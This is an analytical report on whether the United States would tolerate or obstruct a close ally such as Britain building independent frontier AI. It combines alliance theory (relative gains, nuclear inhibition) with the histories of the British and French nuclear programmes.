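# Whether a great power would allow a close ally to acquire independent frontier AI

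## What would it mean for an ally to have its own frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies make them, and several countries that rely on the United States for their defence are weighing whether to build their own, outside Washington's control. Whether Washington would let them was a mostly academic question until June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to shut every foreign national out of its two most advanced models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order lasted under three weeks, but concern about losing access has continued. In July Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, told Computer Weekly that Britain risked having its access "cut off at the whim of its partners". By November *Locked in*, a report from the British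 think tank IPPR, was calling the loss of critical systems a realistic possibility.

In this report, the patron is the stronger state in an alliance, which the weaker one relies on for protection. A close ally is a state that has a defence commitment from the patron and works regularly with its armed forces or intelligence services, as Britain and Japan do with the United States. "Middle power" is a looser term, which in the AI debate usually means an economically advanced or influential state other than the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for influential jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, a definition broad enough to include Kenya and Nigeria. Many middle powers are therefore not close allies of the United States, and advice written for the whole group does not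 always suit an ally, which could lose its security guarantee.

### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In pre-training, the network predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing and code, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each error to make the right answer slightly more likely. In post-training, the developer rewards good answers and completed tasks until the model can serve as an assistant or work alone on a long job. Each step is simple arithmetic, but training requires a vast amount of it. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That many operations would take about 3,200 years on one chip sustaining 10^15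 operations a second, or about twelve days on 100,000 such chips.

Building a frontier AI takes computing power for more than the final training run. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on what a coalition of middle powers would need to reach the frontier, also counts the experiments that come before that run and the coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run a lab's own software. Leicht guesses that the project would need 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips over four years, in data centres that draw 5 to 6 gigawatts (about as much as five or six large nuclear reactors produce), and would cost about $500 billion in total. Leicht warns that the computing figures could be far off, but a project within an order of magnitude of them is still far beyond a university or an ordinary start-up, and Leicht thinks it is beyond any single allied government too.

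An ally could not buy the know-how for frontier AI directly. Leicht's plan has a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of the engineers would have to come from the existing frontier labs, because people there know methods that the labs do not publish. Even rich firms have struggled. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now rents computing power to Anthropic, and Leicht describes Meta's lab as stuck in internal quarrels.

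A newcomer also needs coding agents, but it can't build good ones until it has a good model, so it must use another developer's. An ally trying to end its dependence on American AI would therefore probably have to rely on American AI at first. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building frontier language models.

In December 2026 the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States and China also hold a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment. Among American allies, the companies closest to the frontier are Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Based on outside estimates of the computing power each had used, Schwab and colleagues put both below California's legal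 threshold for computing power as of 30 July 2026. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, and the threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, so an allied company could cross it next year and still be well behind. But a company that has not crossed it is very unlikely to be at the frontier.

### Four things that people call sovereign AI

Governments that promise "sovereign AI" often mean much less than having their own frontier AI. IPPR reports that they define sovereignty broadly, as a country's ability to control and shape the technology it relies on. A research paper from the think tank Chatham House, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), recommends four routes: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging between suppliers. A country could follow any of them without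 training a frontier model. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) mentions an earlier British government's blunter framework for critical technologies, "own-collaborate-access", which did distinguish owning a technology from being able to use it.

The cheapest form is access, where the ally subscribes to a foreign model or signs an agreement to use it. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, describes British partnerships as giving access but doing little to build capability at home. Access lasts only as long as both the supplier and its government allow it. Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (July 2026) described Washington as deciding which NATO members could use the models most capable in cyber operations.

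Running a foreign model on home soil seems more dependable, because the ally's courts and police have power over the building and sensitive data can stay in the country. But the foreign developer still owns the model and decides whether to supply the next one. *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (University of Oxford, 2026) makes the related argument that Britain hosts a good deal of AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it to depend on in a crisis.

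Adapting an open-weight model goes further. The developer has published the trained parameters, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so the ally can run the model indefinitely and retrain it on private data. But the ally has no assurance about the next version, which the original developer may keep private, and the published models trail the best closed ones. Companies such as Mistral have more independence because they train their own models, but they remain what Leicht calls fast-followers, a steady distance behind the leaders. Leicht argues that second place does not help if Washington cuts off access to frontier models, and that importing the better model is cheaper if it does not. I think many officials would reply that this is too simple, since a model some months old might keep most public services running through a short cut-off. That model would still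 not give the ally the capabilities the leaders have.

An ally has an independent capability when it can train, run and improve a frontier model without the patron's continuing consent. The British MP Martin Wrigley suggested a similar standard in a parliamentary debate, describing sovereign technology as "something that a foreign power could not switch off" (Hansard, 2026). *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, made the same case for British AI in October.

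A switch-off test is a little too easy to pass, though. In *AI and sovereignty*, Allas (2026) accepts the British government's claim that its F-35 fighters have no off switch. But Washington could in theory withhold software updates and spare parts, and the fleet would get worse over time. A frontier model would fall behind much faster than a fighter because competitors replace theirs within months, so an ally that could run its model but not build the next one would soon have an outdated model.

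An ally can be independent in this sense without making everything at home, which no state does. Leicht notes that even the United States lacks a complete semiconductor supply chain. An ally that buys American chips can still be independent if it could find others, or carry on long enough without them, if Washington refused to sell it more. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, as Allas argues of sovereignty in general, and some cases will be arguable. It is also not obvious that an ally should want it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and for most countries impossible, and prefers to define sovereignty as the ability to act with choice. What an ally should aim for is a separate question from how a patron would respond if it aimed higher, as some ministers may want to do. According to Beyond the Vote's *Science,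 innovation and technology Committee*, Britain's technology secretary has named frontier models among the things in which she would like sovereign capability.

### Hosting without control: Google DeepMind

Britain already hosts frontier work. Demis Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, a Californian lab, in 2023. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London and develops Gemini, one of the few model families at the frontier. Britain would therefore have a frontier developer if the only test were where a lab has its headquarters.

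The events of August 2026 show why that count misleads. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of the lab and of Gemini, reporting to Pichai, while Hassabis gave up daily management to become chair. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that this would free Hassabis for larger questions about the future of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's Californian headquarters earlier in the year, the head of an important coding effort had also left Britain for California, and many of the leaders behind Gemini were now in one place. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, gives two competing accounts of why Hassabis stepped back. For Britain, the reason matters less than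 the American company's right to make the decision.

The same holds for military use. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google made a deal in April letting the Pentagon use its technology, and that several employees publicly said they had resigned over it. The British government works with Google DeepMind by agreement, whereas an owner could direct the lab without one. Under the *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company "may offer engineering expertise" to government departments and will try to develop a version of Gemini suited to England's national curriculum.

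Hosting a lab still has some value. Google says London remains an important hub, and Hassabis is staying there. Skilled people who leave can also start companies. David Silver, a veteran of the London office, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital. Britain also has legal power over premises and staff on its territory. But the frontier models and most of the computing power are still in the United States, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). If a British government seized the London office in a dispute, it would gain the premises and some very good researchers, but probably not a working frontier programme.

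### What "allow" covers

A patron has more choices than yes and no. Five responses cover most of the range, from the friendliest to the most hostile.

| Response | What the patron does | What this might look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Supplies something the ally could not easily get elsewhere, knowing its purpose | Gives the ally priority for chips, or shares training methods |
| Tolerate | Neither helps nor hinders, and lets ordinary trade continue | Lets Nvidia fill the ally's orders like any other customer's |
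| Attach conditions | Helps or consents in return for some control | Licenses chips if the ally accepts inspections or limits on who may use the model |
| Obstruct | Makes the project slower or dearer without trying to end it | Delays licences, or presses other suppliers not to sell |
| Prevent | Sets out to end the project and accepts serious costs to do so | Bars all chip sales, or threatens to withdraw its security guarantee |

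A great power allows an ally's project by assisting or tolerating it, and refuses it by obstructing or preventing it. Imposing conditions can count as either, depending on whether they leave the ally independent. An ally that must guard its model against theft is still independent, but one that needs Washington's approval for each training run is not, even if American officials praise the project.

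The scale describes what a patron does, regardless of what it announces or whether its policy works. A patron can try to prevent a project and fail. It can also move along the scale as the project advances, or pursue conflicting policies at once, with one ministry selling equipment while another lobbies against the sale. A single label for a whole case will sometimes hide these changes and conflicts.

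### Why no direct test exists

The United States has not blocked any ally's frontier model, but this is very weak evidence that it would allow one, because no ally has such a model to block. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) states flatly that no middle power can individually match American or Chinese capabilities. Until an ally starts a serious project, we should expect no American intervention whether Washington would stop such a project or allow it, so the lack of intervention gives no reason to prefer either view.

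Existing programmes in allied countries do not show that a great power would allow an ally to build frontier AI either, since it can tolerate a programme out of indifference. Leicht's plan relies on such indifference. He assumes that American officials would rather put up with a European project they dismiss than risk their own supply of parts, and he proposes signing contracts for coding agents before the US government notices that the project might succeed. He expects the government to reconsider once it does notice, and intelligence agencies might then press to stop further chip exports. On Leicht's timetable, a rudimentary model a few months behind the leaders would appear within months of the first computing clusters starting up, and a frontier model perhaps two years after launch. American policy in the project's first year might therefore not predict policy in its second.

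The June order does not prove hostility either, because it restricted the use of American models and did not apply to any ally's own. A real test would need an ally that had committed the money, ordered the chips and developed a model close enough to the leaders that American officials had to take it seriously. For now, the evidence has to come from how patrons responded when allies pursued nuclear weapons and other strategic technologies, and from how Washington handles the chips and models an ally would need to begin.

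## Why might a great power fear its own ally's strength?

How a patron responds to an ally's project depends partly on whether it expects to gain or lose from the ally's extra strength. International relations scholars have debated this for decades, mostly about trade and nuclear weapons. Realists think states compete for power and security even when they are allies, so a patron has reason to worry about an ally's growing strength. Liberals, in the scholarly, not party-political, sense, think democracy and shared institutions remove most of that danger, and that a patron usually does better with strong allies than with weak ones.

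### A capability can outlast a friendship

Realists argue that because no world government can make an ally keep its promises, a careful patron considers what the ally could do if its intentions changed. One election can change those intentions, but a capability usually lasts longer. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, argues that a country that gets nuclear weapons will probably keep them for good, whether or not it stays a friend. In the 1980s Washington overlooked Pakistan's weapons programme because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The programme later became a source of technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya, and some American officials now worry that Pakistan is developing long-range missiles to deter the United States. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake when it helped China towards the bomb. The two countries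 then fell out, and their troops clashed on the border in 1969.

Neither case is much like Britain or Japan. Pakistan was a partner of convenience, and the Soviet Union and China were dictatorships whose alliance worked for only about a decade. The chance that Britain turns on the United States is surely much lower. But Dalton adds that an ally may want its own weapons in order to depend less on the United States. If so, the allies most eager for an independent capability will tend to be those that trust their patron least, so the patron can't judge them by the average ally's record of loyalty.

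Pakistan's case also shows that an ally's technology can harm its patron even while the two governments remain friendly, because the technology can leak through theft or a private sale.

### Why unequal gains matter among friends

A patron might also object to an ally's progress because of relative gains, meaning what one state gains compared with another. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), put the idea into a formula for how much a state values a joint project:

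U = V − k(W − V)

A great power may reject a project that would benefit it if its ally would gain more. Suppose a project would give the great power 3 and the ally 5. The project's value to the great power is its own gain minus k times the gap between the two gains, where k measures how much it minds that gap. If k is 0.5, the project is worth 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the great power takes part. If k is 2, the project is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and the great power turns it down despite the absolute gain of 3.

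Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its own gains and its partner's, to be lower towards an old ally than towards an old enemy, but still above zero. He also expected k to rise when security is at stake, when the state's own power is in relative decline, and when the partner could easily turn its gains into other kinds of power. An ally's frontier AI would bear heavily on security and be easy to convert into other kinds of power, so friendship would have to offset a large increase in k.

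Grieco's book *Cooperation among Nations* describes states as "defensive positionalists", which often refuse to cooperate because they fear that their partners will gain more. The book applies this theory to trade rules from the Tokyo Round, international negotiations in the 1970s in which the United States bargained with its European allies.

Other scholars accepted that relative gains can matter but thought Grieco overstated their importance. Duncan Snidal argued that the worry shrinks as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses a good bargain with one partner falls behind all the others. Robert Powell argued that states care about a gap when the winner could later use it to threaten them with force, and care much less when war would be too damaging to be a real option. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco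 replied that Snidal had assumed the realist problem away, and that Powell's model, though useful, left out other reasons to care about a gap.

Michael Mastanduno's 1991 study of the American response to Japan in fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television found that relative gains worried American officials, although the worry shaped policy more in some cases than in others. Few of these officials expected to fight Japan, but they feared losing industrial and technological leadership, as they did in the dispute over Japanese semiconductors. Their reaction suggests that Powell's reasoning is too optimistic about Britain. It implies that Washington should hardly care about Britain's relative gains, since neither government plans for war with the other.

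Realists have a harder time answering Snidal's point in the case of AI. The United States compares itself with China as well as with its allies, so an ally's gain that strengthens the coalition against China may improve the American position even if it narrows the American lead over that ally.

### What dependence buys the patron

Even a patron that trusted an ally completely would lose something if the ally became self-sufficient. James Morrow argued in 1991 that an alliance between a strong and a weak state is usually an exchange. The weak state gets security and gives up some of its autonomy, for example by hosting bases or supporting policies it would otherwise oppose. *Asymmetric Alliance Treaties* (Turney 2017) describes a similar trade, in which the stronger state extends the reach of its foreign policy. Morrow also found that unequal alliances last longer on average than alliances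 between equals. An ally that can provide its own security has less reason to keep making these concessions.

Glenn Snyder, who wrote the standard account of bargaining between allies, described two fears that pull a patron in opposite directions. As Lanoszka (2018) explains in *Atomic Assurance*, if the patron's promise of protection is very firm, the ally may press its own quarrels harder and pull the patron into a war it does not want, which scholars call entrapment. If the promise is weak, the ally fears abandonment and may arm itself or act rashly before its enemy does.

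An independent capability can worsen the patron's fear of entrapment even as it eases the ally's fear of abandonment. Dalton gives the example of Yoon Suk-yeol, the South Korean president who sent drones over Pyongyang in 2024, hoping to provoke a North Korean response that would justify martial law. A war would have involved the American troops stationed in South Korea, and Dalton thinks the episode would have been even more dangerous if South Korea had had nuclear weapons.

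The ally's fear of abandonment also helps the patron by making the ally easier to bargain with. Blankenship (2018) argues in *Promises under Pressure* that patrons still reassure their allies because allies can leave or loosen their ties. The more credible that threat, and the more it would harm the patron, the more reassurance the ally gets. Blankenship tested this on American statements and allied contributions between 1950 and 2010, and on the records of four alliances in the 1960s and 1970s. He found that the United States used reassurance to keep allies from pursuing nuclear weapons or a separate understanding with the Soviet Union.

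An ally that could plausibly build its own frontier AI might get a better offer from its patron without ever building it, which complicates the realist story. A government that wants more dependable access to American models might therefore benefit from appearing able to manage without them. But a patron may be generous in order to keep the ally dependent, so its generosity towards an ally that stopped short is weak evidence of how it would treat one that went ahead.

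A patron also keeps leverage in other fields when an ally becomes independent in one. In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in invading Egypt despite strong American objections, and Washington used economic pressure to force them out. Dalton treats the Suez crisis as a warning about how little control a patron has over nuclear-armed allies. It may also show how much control remains, since Britain had tested its first bomb in 1952 and still had to withdraw.

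Lanoszka likewise concludes that economic and technological dependence is a patron's best tool for stopping an ally's weapons programme. Threats to remove troops or end the alliance tend to backfire, because they confirm the fear that made the ally want weapons. If AI becomes as important to economies as many governments expect, having its own frontier models would free an ally from part of the economic pressure that worked on Britain, which nuclear weapons could not have done.

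### Strategies of inhibition

Realists draw their best historical evidence from American nuclear policy. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that since 1945 the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, among friends as well as enemies. Its methods, which scholars had usually studied as separate policies, include treaties, sanctions, security guarantees and even preventive military action. Gavin thinks the United States used them to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action.

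A security guarantee is a form of inhibition because an ally that trusts it has less need for its own nuclear weapons. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*, quote a 2018 official American review that describes guarantees in much this way. A great power can therefore be generous to an ally and oppose its independence as part of the same policy.

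According to the influential theory of the "nuclear revolution", a few bombs that could survive an attack are enough to deter an invader and are little use for anything else. If so, the United States should have been fairly calm about its allies getting the bomb, or even approved. Gavin points out in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) that it instead went to great lengths to stop them, and often worked with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to do so. This is hard to explain if a great power's response to another state's weapons depends only on whether the two are friends.

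In *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) explains the American attitude by arguing that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts some states more than others. A state strong enough to send its armed forces into another country loses much of that advantage once the country can threaten nuclear retaliation. States that could never have sent forces there lose little, and may even gain, because the new weapons restrict their stronger competitors.

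Kroenig's later article *Force or Friendship?* tested this against the simpler idea that great powers oppose their enemies' weapons and worry less about their friends'. He found some support for both explanations in great-power policy from 1945 to 2000, but the ability to project power explained that policy significantly better.

Kroenig's theory is better at explaining why great powers differ from each other than why one great power treats some allies differently from others. The United States can project force almost everywhere, so the theory predicts that it will oppose almost any country acquiring nuclear weapons. The theory also has to be read more broadly to cover a close ally such as Britain, which Washington has no plans to invade. There, Washington would lose the freedom to put pressure on the ally and to manage a crisis without asking it.

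The claim that Washington treated friends and enemies alike may also be too strong. Reviewers in a forum published by ISSF, an online venue for international security scholars, thought the newer histories showed more American pressure than people had assumed. But one reviewer thought these histories had not fully overturned the older view that Washington was gentler with the allies it most needed. Lanoszka also doubts that American interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was constant, and suggests it was sometimes a by-product of other aims. The record supports the view that the United States strongly tended to resist that spread, but how hard it resisted varied with the ally's value and the politics of the moment.

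### The case for a stronger ally

Liberals can also point to a major historical example. After 1945 the United States could have exploited its weakened allies, but it helped rebuild their economies and supported their defence. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that this was because "among friends, security can be a nonrivalrous good", meaning that one country can become safer without making another less safe.

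In the first decade of the Cold War, Washington wanted its European allies to become stronger than they were willing to be. *Stuck Onshore*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how American governments hoped to build up France and West Germany until they could face the Soviet Union by themselves, so that American troops could go home. The article attributes the plan's failure largely to the allies' fears that the Soviet Union would attack before the build-up was complete.

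That is good evidence against the view that patrons always prefer weak allies, but the plan relied heavily on conventional armies. According to Gavin, Washington was trying from the early 1950s to keep the same allies from building their own nuclear weapons. A patron can welcome an ally's strength in general and still resist the one capability that would let the ally manage without the patron.

Some American strategists would now accept allied nuclear weapons. Montgomery and Yoshihara divide them into "restrainers", who want the United States to take on fewer commitments everywhere, and "prioritizers", who want it to pull back from some regions to concentrate on China. Both groups think an ally that can defend itself reduces the burden on the United States, and a nuclear-armed Japan might also make China more cautious.

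Montgomery and Yoshihara think the United States would not actually save anything if Japan built nuclear weapons. While Japan was building them, it would be a bigger target for its neighbours, and Washington would have to help it finish quickly and safely. Even afterwards, Japan would need much American support. Dalton adds that in a war with Japan, China would expect the United States to join in and would plan attacks on American forces, even if Japan had its own bomb.

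Taking office may also change people's views. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, had discussed friendly proliferation in his think-tank writings. According to CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, he said after taking office that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation.

A patron also has less reason to fear an ally that is a democracy. Democracies have very rarely fought wars against each other, a pattern Michael Doyle and many later scholars have studied. Some scholars Lanoszka discusses think democracies are also more predictable allies, because outsiders can see how they make decisions and because their treaties are hard to ratify. If they are right, Washington runs less risk in accepting a capability in Canada or Japan than it ran in Pakistan. But the democratic record mainly concerns war. Democracy does not protect against theft, and Suez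 shows that democracies can quarrel badly over a third country.

Institutions might deal with some of what remains. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state can make its power acceptable by tying itself to rules and giving weaker states a say, and that weaker states then cooperate more willingly. An ally could tie itself in the same way, by agreeing to joint planning or opening its facilities to inspectors, so that the patron would not have to rely on the ally's good intentions. The realist John Mearsheimer doubts that institutions can do this, because he thinks they mostly reflect the interests of powerful states and have little effect of their own. That seems too sweeping for inspections, which at least give the patron earlier warning if an ally begins to cheat, even though they can't make it stop.

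A patron that obstructs an ally because it fears divergence may cause some of that divergence. If an ally sought the bomb, Dalton writes, Washington would have to either tolerate the weapons and abandon sixty years of policy, or impose sanctions and put the alliance at risk. An ally that loses confidence in its patron may also look for other partners. Dalton quotes Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who warned in January 2026 that "allies will diversify to hedge against uncertainty".

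### A simple model of the patron's choice

The realist and liberal arguments can fit into one rule. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, and no government decides by formula. The patron obstructs the ally's project if

L + pD − B > C

A great power that lets an ally acquire independent frontier AI would lose leverage over it, and would suffer damage if the technology leaked or the ally's policy diverged from its own. But a stronger ally would help against their common rival, and obstructing the ally would have drawbacks, including harm to the alliance. Realists tend to think that the lost leverage and the risk of damage are large, while liberals tend to think that the ally's help and the drawbacks of obstruction are large.

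| Case | L | p | D | B | C | L + pD − B | Patron's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest stakes | 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | Tolerates |
| Greater possible damage | 4 | 0.2 | 50 | 6 | 5 | 8 | Obstructs |
| Greater damage, smaller risk | 4 | 0.1 | 50 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Tolerates |
| Greater damage, more help | 4 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Tolerates |

Raising D from 10 to 50 changes the patron's response even if the ally remains just as friendly. When D is 10, the patron obstructs the project only if p is above 0.7, but when D is 50, it does so once p passes 0.14. A patron that readily trusts an ally with an ordinary technology may therefore not trust it with a very dangerous one. D would be largest if the technology could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every other state.

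B may also rise with the stakes, since a technology that could do great harm in the wrong hands may be very useful in an ally's. With D at 50, the patron tolerates the project again once B reaches 9. If B rose fivefold along with D, from 6 to 30, the left side would be −16, and the patron would do better to help. For frontier AI, B might well rise more slowly than D, because the United States already has the capability and a second supplier inside the alliance would partly duplicate it. The second supplier would still be a useful reserve if American systems failed.

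The rule assumes that obstruction works. If it might fail, the patron should multiply the left side by the chance that it succeeds. With D at 50 and the other numbers at their original values, obstruction is worthwhile only if that chance is above five in eight. Obstruction is less likely to work against an ally with other suppliers, so the patron might tolerate such an ally's project without trusting the ally. The terms also affect each other, since an ally that has fought its patron over a project has more reason to diverge later, which raises p.

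### What the historical record can test

Both schools can explain why a patron helps its ally in some ways and resists it in others, so a few cases of friendliness or pressure will not show which school is right. They differ more clearly on when a patron applies pressure and for what purpose.

| Evidence | What realists expect | What liberals expect |
|---|---|---|
| An ally and a rival start similar programmes | The patron resists both, with gentler methods for the ally | The patron resists the rival and largely accepts the ally |
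| The ally gets close to independence | Resistance grows | Resistance stays low, or help increases |
| The patron attaches conditions to its help | The conditions keep the ally dependent | The conditions guard against leaks and leave the ally free to act |
| The common rival grows more threatening | The patron asks more of the ally but withholds the most powerful technology | The patron shares more, including the most powerful technology |

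Kroenig's theory also predicts that a patron able to project force into its ally's region will resist harder than one that cannot. The patron's behavior after the ally has succeeded is a weaker test. Obstruction can no longer preserve much leverage by then, so realists and liberals would both expect the patron to accept the new capability.

The record also leaves out projects that never began. Lanoszka finds that deterring an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than ending a programme already under way, so a patron's influence may be greatest in cases where no dispute arose. Guarantees did not stop all allies from considering nuclear weapons, however. By his count, about thirty states have at least considered them since 1945, and more than half were aligned with the United States. Most allies that considered the bomb gave it up, but some may have done so because of the cost or opposition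 at home. Historians need evidence that a patron's pressure changed the ally's decision before they can credit the patron with stopping a programme.

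## Which allies built nuclear weapons, and how did their patrons respond?

Britain, France, Israel and China all built nuclear weapons while relying on a stronger partner. Britain and France belonged to NATO, and China had a defence treaty with the Soviet Union. Israel had no defence treaty with the United States, although President John F. Kennedy told its foreign minister in 1962 that the United States would support Israel if it were invaded.

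All four countries got the bomb, so their patrons either failed to stop them or did not really try. The cases can show how a patron treats an ally that keeps pursuing the bomb, but not how often pressure works, because they leave out allies that gave up, such as West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

### Britain

Britain began as a partner. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their atomic work, most of it in the United States. According to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), this would produce a weapon sooner and avoid wasting wartime resources on large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. They promised never to use the bomb against each other. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange everything they knew, but sharing information about large plants required separate arrangements approved by a joint committee. Churchill also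 let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. So even when Washington was most generous, it kept some control over the industrial knowledge Britain would need to make bombs by itself.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill promised to continue full nuclear collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. American officials had no authenticated copy of the promise, so the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

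*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how the partnership broke down. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. American negotiators doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also worried that a new agreement, which they might have to register with the United Nations, would damage talks there on international control of atomic energy.

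Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the promise covered basic science but not the design of plants. Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own wartime work for the joint project and was entitled to the results. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less readily when Britain would benefit. By reading the promise this way, Truman withheld exactly the knowledge Britain lacked, though the American worries may have been sincere.

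Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to give atomic bomb information to any other country, punishable by death or life imprisonment. The United States was now obstructing Britain after previously assisting it.

Britain had uranium ore to bargain with. Britain and the United States were splitting new ore equally, so Britain was piling up ore it could not yet use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they agreed that the United States would get most of the ore and that the two sides would exchange information in nine areas. But the act still limited what the Americans could share, and Britain got little of the help it most needed. Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted.

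By then the British government had decided to build its own bomb. Lanoszka traces that decision to the memory of facing Germany alone in 1940 and to a desire for prestige. The programme's chief scientist called the bomb "the discriminative test for a first class power". Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

Britain and the United States resumed close cooperation only in the late 1950s. President Dwight Eisenhower thought that sharing atomic technology was useful diplomacy, and helping Britain would not add another nuclear power because it already had the bomb. Both governments also wanted to repair relations after Suez. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which alarmed NATO governments. Britain received sixty American Thor missiles under a "dual-key" arrangement, in which Britain owned and operated them and the United States kept custody of the warheads.

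In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" of its own. As the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* explains, this in effect meant Britain, the only ally with nuclear weapons at the time. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July, and it is still in force. The amendment gave an ally that wanted nuclear weapons a reason to develop them independently, because it could receive American designs only after making substantial progress by itself.

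Britain next needed a way to deliver its bombs, because Soviet air defences were making its bombers obsolete and its own missile projects had disappointed. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan therefore arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that a bomber could launch from outside Soviet airspace. Skybolt failed its early tests, and in 1962 the Kennedy administration told London that it might cancel the missile. Lanoszka sees the dispute as political rather than technical, because Washington wanted to bring its allies' nuclear forces into a NATO force under American leadership. At Nassau in December, Kennedy agreed to sell Britain the submarine-launched Polaris missile instead. Macmillan agreed to assign the missiles to NATO, except when Britain's "supreme national interests" were at stake.

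The result was a partly independent British nuclear force. By the early 1970s Britain had four submarines with sixteen missiles each. It had built the submarines and the warheads, but the missiles were American, as were parts of the navigation, communications and fire-control systems. British commanders could still have destroyed Moscow without American help. Britain now uses the American Trident missile, which Margaret Thatcher had to request from Washington in the early 1980s. Britain can fire its weapons without American consent, but it can't easily replace its missiles without that consent.

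Some American officials wanted Britain to give up its Polaris nuclear missile programme. George Ball, a senior diplomat, urged President Lyndon Johnson to use Britain's financial weakness to persuade it to do so. Johnson refused, mainly because he wanted British forces to keep sharing the burden of defence overseas while the United States fought in Vietnam.

### France

French officials began planning for a bomb in 1954, and France tested one in the Algerian desert in February 1960. They doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Europe, and American pressure on France during the Suez crisis increased that doubt.

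The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified papers, shows that American officials were divided over the French nuclear program. Eisenhower was willing to share nuclear technology with France, but US law prohibited it, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, preferred to delay. Other officials feared that a French bomb would start an arms race in Western Europe or trigger a nuclear war, and they were also quarrelling with Paris about how to run NATO. Before France's first nuclear test, American policy was closest to toleration, since the United States gave France little help but made no great effort to stop it.

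Much of the worry was about West Germany. Badalassi and Gloriant's *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence* describes an American fear that the French force would put irresistible pressure on the Germans to build their own. Andreas Lutsch, a historian who contributed to the book, thinks the fear was exaggerated and that even American help for France would not have decisively affected German policy. A patron can therefore obstruct one ally because it expects, perhaps wrongly, that another will follow.

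Even after its successful test, France did not get the treatment that Britain had received. After the Nassau meeting Kennedy offered France Polaris too, but President Charles de Gaulle refused a force tied to NATO. By April 1964 the United States was obstructing France. That month the Johnson administration formally ruled out help for French nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, and restricted the sale of powerful computers. In 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command.

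France could hold out partly because Washington had little economic leverage over it. Between 1950 and 1973 the French economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's, according to Lanoszka, and by 1965 France was exchanging surplus dollars for gold, which put pressure on the American currency. The United States had been able to threaten the pound in 1956, but a decade later it had no comparable way to threaten the franc.

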